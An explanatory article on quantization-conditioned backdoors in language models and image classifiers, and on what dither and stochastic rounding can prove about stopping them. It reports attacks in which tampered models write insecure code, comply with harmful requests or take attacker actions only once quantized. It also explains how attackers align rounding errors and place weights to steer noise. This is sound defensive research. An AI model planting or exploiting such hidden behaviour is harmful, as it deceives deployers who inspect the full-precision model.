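# Can dithering and randomized rounding guarantee that hidden behaviours do not survive model compression?

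## How a model can change its behaviour when it is compressed

Quantization compresses a neural network by replacing each of its weights with one of a small set of values that take fewer bits to store. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they determine how the network behaves. A large language model has billions of them. Researchers long studied quantization mainly for its effect on accuracy. Around 2021, several groups also began to treat it as a security problem, because someone who prepares the weights carefully can make a network behave well at full precision and misbehave once another person quantizes it. Researchers call these quantization-conditioned backdoors. A plainer name is precision-conditioned behaviour, meaning behaviour that appears only once the model is quantized.

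This kind of attack relies on knowing in advance how each weight will round, so an obvious countermeasure is to make the rounding unpredictable. Stochastic rounding rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the original weight. Dithering adds random noise to each weight before rounding it. Mathematicians have proved theorems about the errors that both techniques produce, so it is reasonable to ask for a guarantee and not only for encouraging test results. But it is not obvious how much these theorems about numerical errors can help prove about a model's behaviour.

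### Rounding one block by hand

Trained models usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits. According to *Quantization concepts*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs a popular hub for sharing models, an 8-bit model is roughly a quarter of the size of its 32-bit original. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it takes up a little over 4 gigabytes, which is small enough for an ordinary computer.

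The software first divides the weights into blocks. At 4 bits, a block of 64 or 128 weights usually balances accuracy and overhead well, according to *any4* (2025), a paper on 4-bit number formats. For each block, the software computes one number, the scale, usually from the largest absolute weight in the block. The scale sets the step Δ, which is the distance between neighbouring allowed values on an evenly spaced grid. An unusually large weight stretches the grid for every weight that shares its scale, so it affects fewer weights when blocks are small (Blumenberg, Graave and Fingscheidt, 2025, *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)*).

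Nearest rounding then sends each weight to the closest allowed value. The 8-bit formula in *Qrazor* (2025) multiplies each weight by 127, divides by the block's largest weight, ignoring sign, and rounds to a whole number. A 4-bit version uses 7 instead of 127, which gives integers from −7 to 7. In a toy block of eight weights where that largest weight is −0.70, the scale is 0.70 and the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

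| Original weight | Weight ÷ Δ | Stored integer | Value after rounding | Weights that round to this value | A second block with the same integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.36 |
| −0.17 | −1.7 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.25 to −0.15 | −0.24 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.06 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | fixed, since it sets the scale | −0.70 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.16 |
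| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.26 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.06 |

The computer stores only the eight integers and the scale. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each integer by Δ to recover the values in the fourth column. No weight has changed by more than half a step, and the weight that set the scale has not changed.

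Practical formats differ from this one mostly in where their allowed values lie. NF4, a common 4-bit format, has 16 allowed values, spaced more closely near zero. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes NF4, another 4-bit format (FP4) and the 8-bit format LLM.int8() as a single procedure with three different lists of allowed values, so the even grid in the table reasonably represents all three.

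### Many models, one rounded form

The fifth column of the table matters most for security. Any weight between 0.35 and 0.45 rounds to 0.40, and its original value cannot be recovered from the quantized model. A weight can therefore move anywhere within half a step of its rounded value without changing the quantized model, provided that the weight that sets the scale does not change.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by considering every set of weights W′ for which Q(W′) = Q(W), where W is all the weights of a model and Q is the rounding rule. On an even grid, these sets form a box with one side per weight, each side one grid step long. All the full-precision models in the box have the same quantized form, but the paper proves that they can behave differently. The proof adjusts a weight that influences an output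 and has room to move within its rounding interval. This changes the full-precision model's output but leaves the quantized model the same. If the full-precision model was close to undecided between two answers, the adjustment can change its answer.

That proposition is weak on its own, because it guarantees only some difference, not a harmful one. The two blocks in the table better illustrate what an attacker can do with many weights at once. Suppose a unit multiplies each of the eight weights by an input, adds the results, and signals when the total is above zero. If every input is 1, the original block totals 0.25 and its rounded form totals 0.20, so the unit signals in both cases. The second block totals −0.08 at full precision, so the unit does not signal. But the second block has the same integers after quantization, so it then also totals 0.20 and the unit signals. If that signal stood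 for something harmful, an inspector who examined the second block at full precision would have seen no sign of it.

The attack works by making the rounding errors point in the same direction. In the original block, the errors have mixed signs and largely cancel, with a sum of −0.05. In the second block, each of the seven free weights is 0.04 below its nearest allowed value, so nearest rounding raises all seven, by 0.28 in total. Nothing in ordinary training pushes rounding errors to align like this, but an attacker can align them deliberately across billions of weights.

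In principle, the attacker starts with a quantized model that misbehaves and looks for a well-behaved full-precision model in the box around it. The box may not contain one, as Egashira and colleagues acknowledge. Its size depends on the scales, and therefore on the largest weights. In their comparison of two small language models, Phi-2 had more large weights than StarCoder-1b and wider intervals, averaging 0.00075 against 0.00044. The attack opened a gap of up to 80.1 percentage points between the full-precision and quantized behaviour of Phi-2, and up to 56.3 points for StarCoder-1b. This fits the expectation that a larger box gives the attacker more room, but two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

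### From image classifiers to language models

The first demonstrations used small image classifiers. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to be accurate at 32 bits but to show a chosen fault after rounding. One of their datasets was CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. One network classified 93.2% of the test pictures correctly at 32 bits but 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. A normally trained network of the same design scored 93.6% at both precisions.

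In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues tied the fault to a white square in the corner of the picture. The attack success rate, meaning the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, rose from 11.3% at 32 bits to 99.2% at 8 bits. The attack was less effective on another network design, where the rate stayed near 30% at 8 bits and reached 96.2% only at 4 bits. Gaps this large do not arise by accident. When they gave 40 networks a conventional backdoor that was not designed to exploit rounding, quantization changed the success rate by about 9.6 points on average.

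Egashira and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to language models, where the range of possible harms is wider. In their most striking case, they tampered with StarCoder-3b, a model that writes computer code. They measured code security as the share of completions in which an automatic analyser found no vulnerability. At full precision, the original model scored 70.5% and the tampered model 82.6%, so a user who compared the two on security would have preferred the tampered one. The tampered model's score fell to 2.8% after 8-bit quantization, and to 5.6% and 7.2% under the two 4-bit formats. Its score on a general programming test hardly differed from the original's (19.8% after 8-bit quantization against 20.2%), so a check of ordinary competence would not have revealed the tampering.

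The same method produced quite different behaviours. A tampered Gemma-2b refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests at full precision and up to 39.1% once quantized. Another version mentioned a fast-food brand in 0.13% of its answers before quantization and in up to 74.7% after it. Phi-3's developers had trained it specifically for safety, but its rate on the brand-name test still rose from 0.27% to 72.3%.

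Those attacks depended on exact intervals, which some popular formats do not offer. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and ollama, two programs for running language models locally. Its most widely used variants, the k-quants, choose each scale by searching over a whole group of weights, so the interval around one weight depends on all the others in the group. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that approximate intervals are enough for an attack. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, prepared to attack nine GGUF variants at once, wrote secure code 100.0% of the time at full precision, but only 11.3% to 44.4% of the time once quantized, depending on the variant.

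With approximate intervals, only about four in five weights in that experiment kept the rounded value that the attacker had started from, but the harmful behaviour still survived. An attacker can therefore succeed without controlling every weight. The changes were not random, however, so the figure does not predict how well the behaviour would survive random rounding.

The 2025 attack only partly transferred to GPTQ, a method that uses sample data to decide how to round. In the brand-name test, it had almost no effect on models compressed with GPTQ. The attack in *Widening the Gap* takes a different approach and has since worked on GPTQ and other advanced methods.

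People commonly download models and run them in compressed form, but it is hard to estimate how many are exposed. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and reports that people who share models for local use usually do so as GGUF files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories in that scan at 226,310. The main campaign that Düzgün uncovered hid a conventional Windows trojan at the end of the files and had nothing to do with rounding, so these figures indicate the scale of the practice but don't measure how often precision-conditioned behaviour occurs in the wild.

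Recent measurements confirm the effect, though its size varies. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested three published attacks on four small language models. The tampered models complied with harmful requests in at most 15% of tests at full precision and in 78% to 92% after quantization. After quantization, the rates of unwanted refusals and inserted content ranged from 11% to 100%.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, studied agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The harmful act required both quantization and a trigger in the input. Even with the trigger present, the full-precision models never performed the act. The quantized models performed it in 76% to 100% of tests, using the format most favourable to the attack in each case. Liu and Yan also loaded the same model from a single file at two precisions, and it behaved as a normal agent at 16 bits but carried out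 the attacker's action on every attempt at 4 bits.

### The order of moves

In all of these attacks the attacker moves first, by fixing the full-precision weights and publishing them. The attacker may know the rounding method down to the last line of code, since the software is public. The attacker cannot change the model after publication, however, and cannot tamper with the software that will quantize it; Liu and Yan and Dardini and colleagues both make these assumptions explicit. The deployer, the party that receives the full-precision model, quantizes it and runs it, moves second. (The attacker in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) controls the rounding itself, which is a different problem.)

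Nearest rounding is deterministic, so the attacker can run the same software and inspect the exact model the deployer will end up with. With random rounding, the deployer first draws random numbers R, normally from a generator that produces them all from one starting number, the seed, and then uses them to round the weights W. The result is Q(W, R). The deployer draws R only after W is fixed, so an attacker who cannot predict R needs weights that are harmless at full precision and harmful under a large share of the possible draws.

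In the second block from the table, the first weight, 0.36, lies six tenths of the way from 0.30 to 0.40, so stochastic rounding rounds it up with probability 0.6. The same holds for all seven free weights. The total now exceeds zero, producing the unwanted signal, only if at least six of the seven go up, which has a probability of 0.6⁷ + 7 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4, or about 16%. Nearest rounding made the signal certain, so this is a large improvement, but it is not a guarantee. Egashira and colleagues report in both papers that random noise weakened their attacks, but they measured this effect and did not prove it.

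Egashira and colleagues point out that choosing the scales for GGUF files takes more computing, so a third party often quantizes the model and uploads the result for everyone else. The order of moves stays the same, with the uploader in the deployer's place, but every downstream user then shares the uploader's single random draw.

### Three strengths of guarantee

People who ask whether random rounding "guarantees" safety may have quite different promises in mind.

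The most modest promise is that the rounding error, E = Q(W, R) − W, has the same probability distribution whatever weights W the attacker picked. An attacker could then no longer line errors up by placing weights just below their allowed values, as in the second block. This would remove the mechanism that the known attacks rely on. However, the promise covers only the weights, not the model's inputs or outputs.

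A stronger guarantee is that the compressed model's outputs stay close to those of the full-precision model. This would usually mean that, for an input x, the two outputs differ by at most some amount ε, except with a small probability δ over the random draw. The bound might hold for one input chosen beforehand, for typical inputs, or for all inputs at once. This distinction matters because an attacker with a secret trigger cares only about rare inputs. Independent errors are not enough to guarantee closeness, because they can still add up across a layer or push a unit across a nearby threshold. Errors that average to zero are not enough either. Under stochastic rounding, the second block's average total is exactly its full-precision value, −0.08, but the unit still signals one time in six. Hong and colleagues doubted that anyone could make a model and its quantized version match on every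 input, and called for theoretical or experimental ways to examine how far quantization preserves a model's characteristics.

The strongest guarantee, and the one most users would want, is that the compressed model has no hidden behaviour. Keeping its outputs close to those of the full-precision model doesn't guarantee this, for two reasons. If the full-precision model already contains an ordinary backdoor, a faithful copy will contain it too. And where the model scores two answers almost equally, a permitted difference of ε may be enough to change which one it gives. It is also hard to state what must be absent. Seo and colleagues assume a deployer who does not know whether the model is compromised, which attack produced it, or what behaviour to look for. A guarantee of absence for that deployer would have to cover behaviours that nobody has described.

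## What the theory of subtractive dither proves

Engineers have known for about sixty years how to make a rounding error follow the same distribution whatever value they round. Subtractive dither does this by adding random noise to the value, rounding the sum, then subtracting the same noise. Under the right conditions, this provides the weakest of the three guarantees exactly, and the proof is short. However, common formats for compressed language models break several of those conditions.

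### Origins in picture and sound coding

In the early 1960s Roberts added random noise one quantization step wide to a video signal before quantizing it, then subtracted the same noise afterwards. The remaining error was uniform and independent of the picture, according to the survey *Quantization and Dither* (Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy, 1992). In 1964 Schuchman worked out which kinds of noise have this effect. A later paper by Sherwood was the first to state explicitly that the error is independent of the input, according to *The Theory of Dithered Quantization* (Wannamaker, 2003). Gray and Stockham thought the literature still misunderstood the subject, so they published new proofs for dither with and without the subtraction in *Dithered quantizers* (1993).

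These engineers wanted to remove distortion. Lipshitz and colleagues simulated a pure tone only four quantization steps tall from trough to peak. With rounding to the nearest step, the tone was still visible in the error, and the output contained sharp extra peaks at multiples of the tone's frequency. With subtractive dither, the peaks vanished and the error looked like featureless noise. Without dither, this rounding makes the error a fixed function of the input, so a simple tone produces errors that line up, much like those an attacker creates deliberately.

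### The theorem and its proof

Let Q(y) be the multiple of Δ nearest to y, on an even grid that runs on without end in both directions. Let w be a weight, and draw the dither u uniformly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, independently of w. The deployed value is Q(w + u) − u. The theorem states that the error

e = Q(w + u) − u − w

is uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 for every w, and so independent of w.

To prove it, write y = w + u. The error is then Q(y) − y, the rounding error of y. Plotted against y, it is a sawtooth with period Δ, because increasing y by Δ also increases Q(y) by Δ. Within each period, the error takes every value between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 once and changes at a constant rate, so equal ranges of error correspond to equal lengths of y. The variable y is uniform over an interval of length Δ centred on w, which is one full period. Changing w shifts this interval, but any interval of length Δ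 contains the same errors in the same proportions. The error is therefore uniform, whatever w is.

*HyperQuant* (Domb, Sackstein and Solberg, 2026) proves a more general version of this for quantizers that round several numbers jointly to a point in a regular pattern. The central step, which the paper calls the Crypto Lemma, is that adding a uniformly random amount and keeping only the remainder hides the original number completely, much as a one-time pad hides a message.

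The table shows two weights from the earlier toy block, where Δ is 0.10. The weight 0.42 is from the original block, and 0.36 is its counterpart in the tampered block. Nearest rounding maps both to 0.40. The five draws of u are evenly spaced across the step.

| Dither u | 0.36 + u | Rounded | After subtracting u | Error | 0.42 + u | Rounded | After subtracting u | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
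| −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.02 |
| −0.02 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.04 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| +0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | +0.02 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| +0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | +0.04 |

Both weights receive the same five errors in a different order. Someone who knows u can compute each error exactly, but the weight alone gives no information about the error. Without knowing u, there is therefore no reason to choose a weight of 0.36 over 0.42.

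The error has mean zero and variance Δ²/12, and it never exceeds half a step, the same maximum as under nearest rounding. If every weight gets its own independent draw of u, the errors are also independent of one another, as Lipshitz and colleagues show for values separated in time. If the whole block shared a single u, each error would still be uniform, but weights at the same position within their intervals would all receive the same error, and the attacker could align the errors again.

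### Which kinds of noise work

Uniform noise one step wide is the simplest choice but not the only one. Schuchman's condition describes all the others through the characteristic function of the dither, φ(t), which is the average value of exp(itu). The error is uniform and independent of the input, for every possible input, if and only if

φ(2πk/Δ) = 0 for every nonzero whole number k.

Wannamaker proves both directions. Only the position of u within a step affects the rounding error, so we can cut the distribution of u into pieces of length Δ and stack them. The numbers φ(2πk/Δ) measure how far the stacked distribution departs from flat at each frequency. If they are all zero, as the condition requires, the stacked distribution is flat and the sawtooth argument applies as before.

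For uniform dither one step wide, φ(t) = sin(tΔ/2) / (tΔ/2), which is zero at the required points. Adding several such dithers also works, because their characteristic functions multiply and the zeros remain. Uniform dither half a step wide fails, since φ(2π/Δ) is then about 0.64. A deployer therefore has to match the noise to each block's step size.

Gaussian dither never satisfies the condition exactly, because its characteristic function is never zero, but it can come close. If its standard deviation is half a step, φ(2π/Δ) is about 0.007, and the density of the error differs from uniform by at most 1.4%. At a quarter of a step the difference reaches about 60%, and where the density is high depends on w, a large dependence that an attacker could exploit.

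Dither from a real computer has finitely many levels, so it also satisfies the theorem only approximately. Levy (2013), in *A Study of Subtractive Digital Dither in Single-Stage and Multi-Stage Quantizers*, proves that uniformity and independence hold in the limit as the number of levels grows. For example, the five draws in the table give 0.36 and 0.42 identical sets of errors, but a weight of 0.37 would receive −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, which average 0.01 instead of zero. With N evenly spaced levels, the errors are Δ/N apart, and w can shift the whole set by no more than that spacing. With thousands or millions of levels, this shift is negligible. Domb and colleagues note that their practical way of drawing dither for an eight-dimensional pattern is also only approximately uniform, though they describe an exact alternative.

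### What the deployer ends up running

If the conditions hold for every weight, the deployed model is W + E, where W is the full-precision model and E is a list of uniform errors that are independent of each other and of W. Nearest rounding maps every model in a box around the attacker's quantized model to that quantized model, whereas subtractive dither picks a random point from a box of the same size centred on W.

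Subtractive dither removes the basis of the known attacks. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), for example, the attacker trains the harmful behaviour away at full precision while clamping every weight inside its rounding interval. With dither, two weights in the same interval no longer produce the same deployed value, so the clamping no longer preserves the harmful behaviour after quantization.

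The tampered toy block always signals after nearest rounding. With independent subtractive dither on all eight weights, its total is −0.08 plus eight uniform errors, which exceeds zero and sets off the signal in about 17% of draws. If the whole block shared one u, the figure would be 35%. In the original block, dither switches the signal off in only about 0.06% of draws.

Stochastic rounding gave the tampered block about a 16% chance of signalling, almost the same as the 17% under subtractive dither, so this example alone gives little reason to prefer either method. But the 17% holds for any eight weights that total −0.08 with the same step, wherever they sit in their intervals. Under stochastic rounding, the spread of the error depends on the weights' positions, so an attacker can change the chance by moving them.

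More generally, the probability that the deployed model shows any given behaviour equals the share of the box around W filled by models that show it. The rounding grid affects this probability only through the size of the box. A precision-conditioned behaviour can therefore survive only as a noise-conditioned one, where W behaves well but a substantial share of its randomly disturbed neighbours misbehave.

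Such behaviours exist. Suppose a unit compares two weights that are equal at full precision, and signals if they differ by more than 0.01. It does not signal at full precision or after nearest rounding, because the weights are equal in both cases. Subtractive dither with Δ = 0.10 makes it signal in 81% of draws. The theorem does not rule out this unit, because its only premise is that the errors are random, and random errors are what trigger the unit. Whether an attacker can build a whole language model that works this way is a separate, empirical question.

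The theorem also applies only if the deployer subtracts the dither. The computer has to store the integers and the seed, regenerate u as the model runs, and subtract it from each weight, which takes extra work. A deployer who adds noise, rounds, and runs the rounded weights as they are is using non-subtractive dither, which has a different and weaker theory. Wannamaker complains that engineers often confuse the two.

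### How real quantizers depart from the assumptions

The sawtooth repeats only if the allowed values are **evenly spaced**, as they are in the integer formats but not in NF4 or FP4. Suppose a format allows 0, 0.10 and 0.30, and the deployer uses dither 0.10 wide. A weight of 0.12 plus dither lies between 0.07 and 0.17, so it always rounds to 0.10, and after subtraction it is 0.02 too low on average. An attacker could place many weights like this one to recover the systematic error that dither was meant to remove.

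Dither can also be adapted to an uneven grid. *DASHQuant* (Feng, Indyk and colleagues, 2026), a method for compressing lists of numbers, first passes each number through a smooth curve that makes the uneven grid even. It then shifts the grid by a uniform random amount on the new scale and converts back. Except near the extremes, the error on the new scale is uniform. Converting back stretches the error by an amount that depends on the slope of the curve, so numbers far from zero get larger errors than numbers near it. One version of the method has an average error of exactly zero, which would remove the steady push in one direction. The attacker would still control how much noise each weight receives by choosing the weight's value. An integer format is simpler for a deployer who wants the theorem to apply as stated.

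Real formats have a largest and a smallest allowed value, and weights outside that range are clipped. *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (2018) therefore states Schuchman's condition only for quantizers whose inputs stay within their range. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) shows that a weight outside the range comes out as the nearest end of the range plus the usual uniform noise. In a format whose largest value is 0.70, a weight of 0.83 comes out as 0.70 on average, which is 0.13 too low, and no amount of dither corrects this error.

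Clipping can be avoided, however, by setting the scale from the largest weight in the block, as in the toy example. That weight then sits exactly on the last allowed value. Dither pushes it at most half a step further, so it rounds back to the same value, and by Guo's formula there is no bias. Clipping remains a risk with methods that choose the scale another way, such as the k-quants, which search for it, and with methods that adjust weights during quantization and may push them out of range.

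The assumption that **the step is fixed in advance** is the hardest to meet. Guo applies the theorem to network weights on the condition that the step does not depend on them, but nearly every practical format computes the step from the weights. Once the weights are published, the step is a definite number, so each error is still uniform and averages zero, but the width of its distribution depends on W. In the toy block, changing the largest weight from −0.70 to −1.40 would double both the step and the noise on the other seven weights.

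The pipeline of Domb and colleagues has the same dependence, because it scales each list of numbers by its overall length before dithering. They prove that the average error stays zero, which is enough for their purpose but not quite enough for a defence, because an attacker who picks the largest weights also picks the size of the box from which dither draws the deployed model. Attackers already plant unusually large weights for related reasons. Dither still guarantees that the attacker cannot choose the direction of the errors, only how widely they spread.

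A deployer could instead fix the step before seeing the model. But a 4-bit format has at most 16 allowed values, so fixing the step also fixes the range, and any weight outside that range is clipped. Rejecting every model with such weights would make the theorem apply in full. However, the deployer would then have to reject many models without hidden behaviours, or set the step so wide that ordinary weights have large rounding errors.

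**Separate rounding.** The theorem treats each weight separately, while GPTQ and similar methods round the weights in a row in sequence, adjusting later ones to compensate for earlier errors. Guo shows that part of the guarantee still holds with dither. Each new rounding error is still uniform and independent of everything before it, including the adjusted weight being rounded. The final errors are fixed combinations of these new errors, so they average zero but are no longer independent of each other. This requires the rule for passing errors along to be fixed beforehand. GPTQ computes its rule from sample data that has already run through the earlier layers. The attacker wrote those layers, so here too the attacker can partly influence the shape of the noise. Guo adds that the result does not extend to ordinary stochastic rounding.

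*HyperQuant* offers subtractive dither only for the cache of intermediate results that a language model keeps while processing text, and leaves it off by default. This doesn't show that compression software has tried the method on weights and found it inadequate. Domb and colleagues leave it out for weights because they consider biased rounding harmless there, since the rest of the network compensates for it. That is reasonable when the concern is the accuracy of a model nobody has tampered with, but it doesn't apply to a model whose author arranged the biases.

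### Errors with a chosen distribution

Uniform noise is easy to generate but hard to use in some later arguments, many of which assume Gaussian noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the rounding error would not make the total error Gaussian. Since 2022, Hegazy and Li and their successors have produced quantizers whose total error is exactly Gaussian, or follows another chosen distribution, whatever the input.

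*Compression with Exact Error Distribution for Federated Learning* (Hegazy, Leluc and colleagues, 2023) describes subtractive dither with a random step. If you pick a point at random from the area under a bell curve, its horizontal position follows the bell curve. If you know the point's height, its horizontal position is uniform across the slice of the curve at that height. So the quantizer draws a random height, uses the width of the slice as its step, and applies ordinary subtractive dither. For any one step, the error is uniform and independent of the input. Over the random choice of step, the error is therefore exactly Gaussian and still independent of the input.

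In this direct version, the slices become arbitrarily narrow near the top of the curve, so the step can be tiny and the computer may have to store a huge integer. Hegazy and colleagues also analyse a variant that turns one half of the curve upside down, so that each narrow part on one side joins a wide part on the other. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the step is then at least 2σ√(ln 4), or about 2.35σ. If the inputs lie in an interval of length t, the quantizer needs at most 2 + t/(2.35σ) different integers. *Layered Randomized Quantization for Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning* (2023) uses the same flipped curve.

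Both papers are about federated learning, in which many devices train one model together and send compressed updates to a server. Gaussian compression error can also serve as the noise that protects each participant's privacy. Other work allows a wider range of errors. *Vector Quantization with Error Uniformly Distributed over an Arbitrary Set* (2023) gives a method for rounding several numbers jointly so that the error is uniform over any chosen region, and mixes such regions to produce any continuous error distribution. *Rejection-Sampled Universal Quantization for Smaller Quantization Errors* (2024) states that, for a single number and a single-peaked error distribution, the direct construction already needs the fewest bits possible by a standard measure.

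The deployer of a language model can choose σ before the model arrives. The error then has one known distribution that the attacker cannot influence, which is the modest guarantee in full. However, a limited number of integers restricts how small σ can be. With 16 integers and weights between −0.70 and 0.70, the bound requires σ to be at least about 0.042. That is about 45% larger than the standard deviation of uniform dither on the toy block's grid, which is 0.029. Also, t still depends on the attacker's weights. If one block contains a weight ten times larger than expected, the deployer must use more bits for that block, accept more noise, or clip the weight.

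## What stochastic rounding and non-subtractive dither prove

Non-subtractive dither, which includes stochastic rounding, leaves the dither in, so the deployer doesn't have to subtract it whenever the model runs. The result is an ordinary quantized model that existing software can run without the seed. However, the theorem is weaker than the one for subtractive dither. The average error doesn't depend on the weight, and with the right noise the variance of the error doesn't either, but the full distribution of the error always depends on it.

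### Stochastic rounding as dither

If a weight w lies a fraction p of the way from one allowed value up to the next, on an evenly spaced grid with step Δ, stochastic rounding sends it up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p.

Suppose the deployer adds uniform noise u, between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and then uses nearest rounding. The sum rounds up when it passes the midpoint between the two allowed values, that is, when u > (1/2 − p)Δ. That part of the noise's range has length pΔ out of Δ, so the probability of rounding up is again p. Stochastic rounding is therefore equivalent to adding uniform dither, rounding to the nearest allowed value, and not subtracting the dither afterwards.

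Stochastic rounding is older than dithered video. Forsythe proposed it in 1949, according to *Stochastic rounding* (Croci, Fasi and colleagues, 2022). On decimal machines, he suggested adding a random digit at each position about to be dropped, so that the carry determined whether the number was rounded up or down. Recent chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Graphcore do much the same with binary digits, according to *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026).

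Unlike standard subtractive dither, stochastic rounding also works on uneven grids such as NF4, because it needs only the distances to the two neighbouring allowed values. Δ is then the gap between those two values.

### The average is fixed but the spread is not

If the weight goes up, the error is (1 − p)Δ. If it goes down, the error is −pΔ. The average error is

p × (1 − p)Δ − (1 − p) × pΔ = 0,

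and the variance is

p × (1 − p)²Δ² + (1 − p) × p²Δ² = Δ²p(1 − p).

The table gives four weights between 0.30 and 0.40, with Δ = 0.10 as in the earlier toy block.

| p | Weight | Error if it goes up | Error if it goes down | Mean error | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | never goes up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | +0.09 (10% of draws) | −0.01 (90%) | 0 | 0.09Δ² | 0.30Δ |
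| 0.3 | 0.33 | +0.07 (30%) | −0.03 (70%) | 0 | 0.21Δ² | 0.46Δ |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | +0.05 (50%) | −0.05 (50%) | 0 | 0.25Δ² | 0.50Δ |

An attacker cannot push the errors in a chosen direction because their mean is zero. Not all random rounding has this property. Croci and colleagues describe an early computer that rounded up or down with equal probability wherever the number lay between two allowed values. If those values are Δ apart and the number lies a fraction p of the way from the lower to the upper, the average error is (1/2 − p)Δ, so an attacker could push weights upwards by placing them just above an allowed value.

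Subtractive dither gives every weight an error variance of Δ²/12. *BReD* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither subtractive dither nor stochastic rounding has the smaller variance for every weight. Stochastic rounding has a smaller variance for weights within about 9% of a step of an allowed value, but three times the variance for weights halfway between two allowed values. Its largest errors approach a full step, while those of subtractive dither reach half a step.

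### Choosing where the noise falls

A weight that already equals an allowed value gets no noise. The attacker sets the weights and can work out the allowed values from them, so the attacker decides which weights the noise will disturb.

The attacker cannot hide a precision-conditioned behaviour by putting every weight on an allowed value, because quantization would then change nothing. The weights that must survive have to sit on allowed values, while others sit between them and take the noise. The earlier unit that signals when two equal weights come to differ by more than 0.01 shows how placement matters. After stochastic rounding, it never signals if both weights started on an allowed value, but if both started halfway between allowed values, it signals in the half of all draws where they round in opposite directions.

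The tampered toy block, whose weights total −0.08, signals in about 16% of draws. Another block with the same total and step never signals if six of its seven free weights are already at allowed values and the seventh is a fifth of a step above one, because its total can only become −0.10 or 0.00. The attacker cannot raise the chance much above 16% in a block this small, but can raise it further in larger units. Suppose 1,000 weights feed a unit whose total is 2.0 below its threshold. If all of them lie halfway between allowed values, stochastic rounding pushes the unit over its threshold in about 10% of draws. Subtractive dither would do so in 1.4%, wherever the weights lay.

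The same dependence can weaken theorems that look helpful to a defender. *Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values* (Ma, Yu and Drineas, 2026) proves that stochastic rounding tends to raise the smallest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the least factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Ignoring smaller terms, the paper's lower bound on this value for a matrix with n rows is proportional to Δ√(nν), where ν is the average variance, in units of Δ², in the column with the least noise. If an attacker puts a single column on the grid, ν becomes zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

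### Why the error always depends on the weight

If the dither is not subtracted after quantization, no choice of dither makes the total error independent of the input. Lipshitz and colleagues showed this, and *A theory of nonsubtractive dither* (Wannamaker, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2000) gives the detailed treatment.

The rounded value always lies on the grid, so the error is always a grid value minus the weight. For a weight of 0.36, the possible errors are −0.06, 0.04, and any number that differs from these by a multiple of 0.10. For a weight of 0.42, they are −0.02, 0.08, and so on. The two sets of possible errors have no number in common, so their distributions cannot be equal, whatever noise the deployer adds.

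This argument assumes only that the deployed weight is an allowed value, so it applies to every randomized method that produces a model in a standard quantized format. It does not apply to subtractive dither, because that method can produce weights that are not allowed values, a difference that *Product-Aware Deterministic Rounding for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (2026) also notes.

The total error is the dither plus the rounding error of the dithered value. Suitable noise makes each of these independent of the input, but that doesn't make their sum independent of it. Wannamaker describes the contrary argument as tempting, but it fails because two quantities can each be independent of a third and still determine it together. If you toss two fair coins, you can't tell from either result alone whether they match, but you can from both. In the same way, the dither and the rounding error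 together fix the weight's position within its step.

Wannamaker and colleagues also prove that errors at different moments of a signal cannot in general be independent of each other. That result is about random signals. Published weights are fixed, so the errors are independent if each weight gets its own random draw, although each error's distribution still depends on its weight.

### Fixing the moments one at a time

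Non-subtractive dither can, however, make some statistics of the error independent of the input. The mth moment of the error is the average of its mth power, so the first moment is the mean and, if the mean is zero, the second is the variance. Wannamaker proves that dither made by adding n independent uniform noises, each with a width of one quantization step, makes the first n moments the same for every input, though higher moments still depend on it. Stochastic rounding is the case n = 1, so only the mean of its error is independent of the input.

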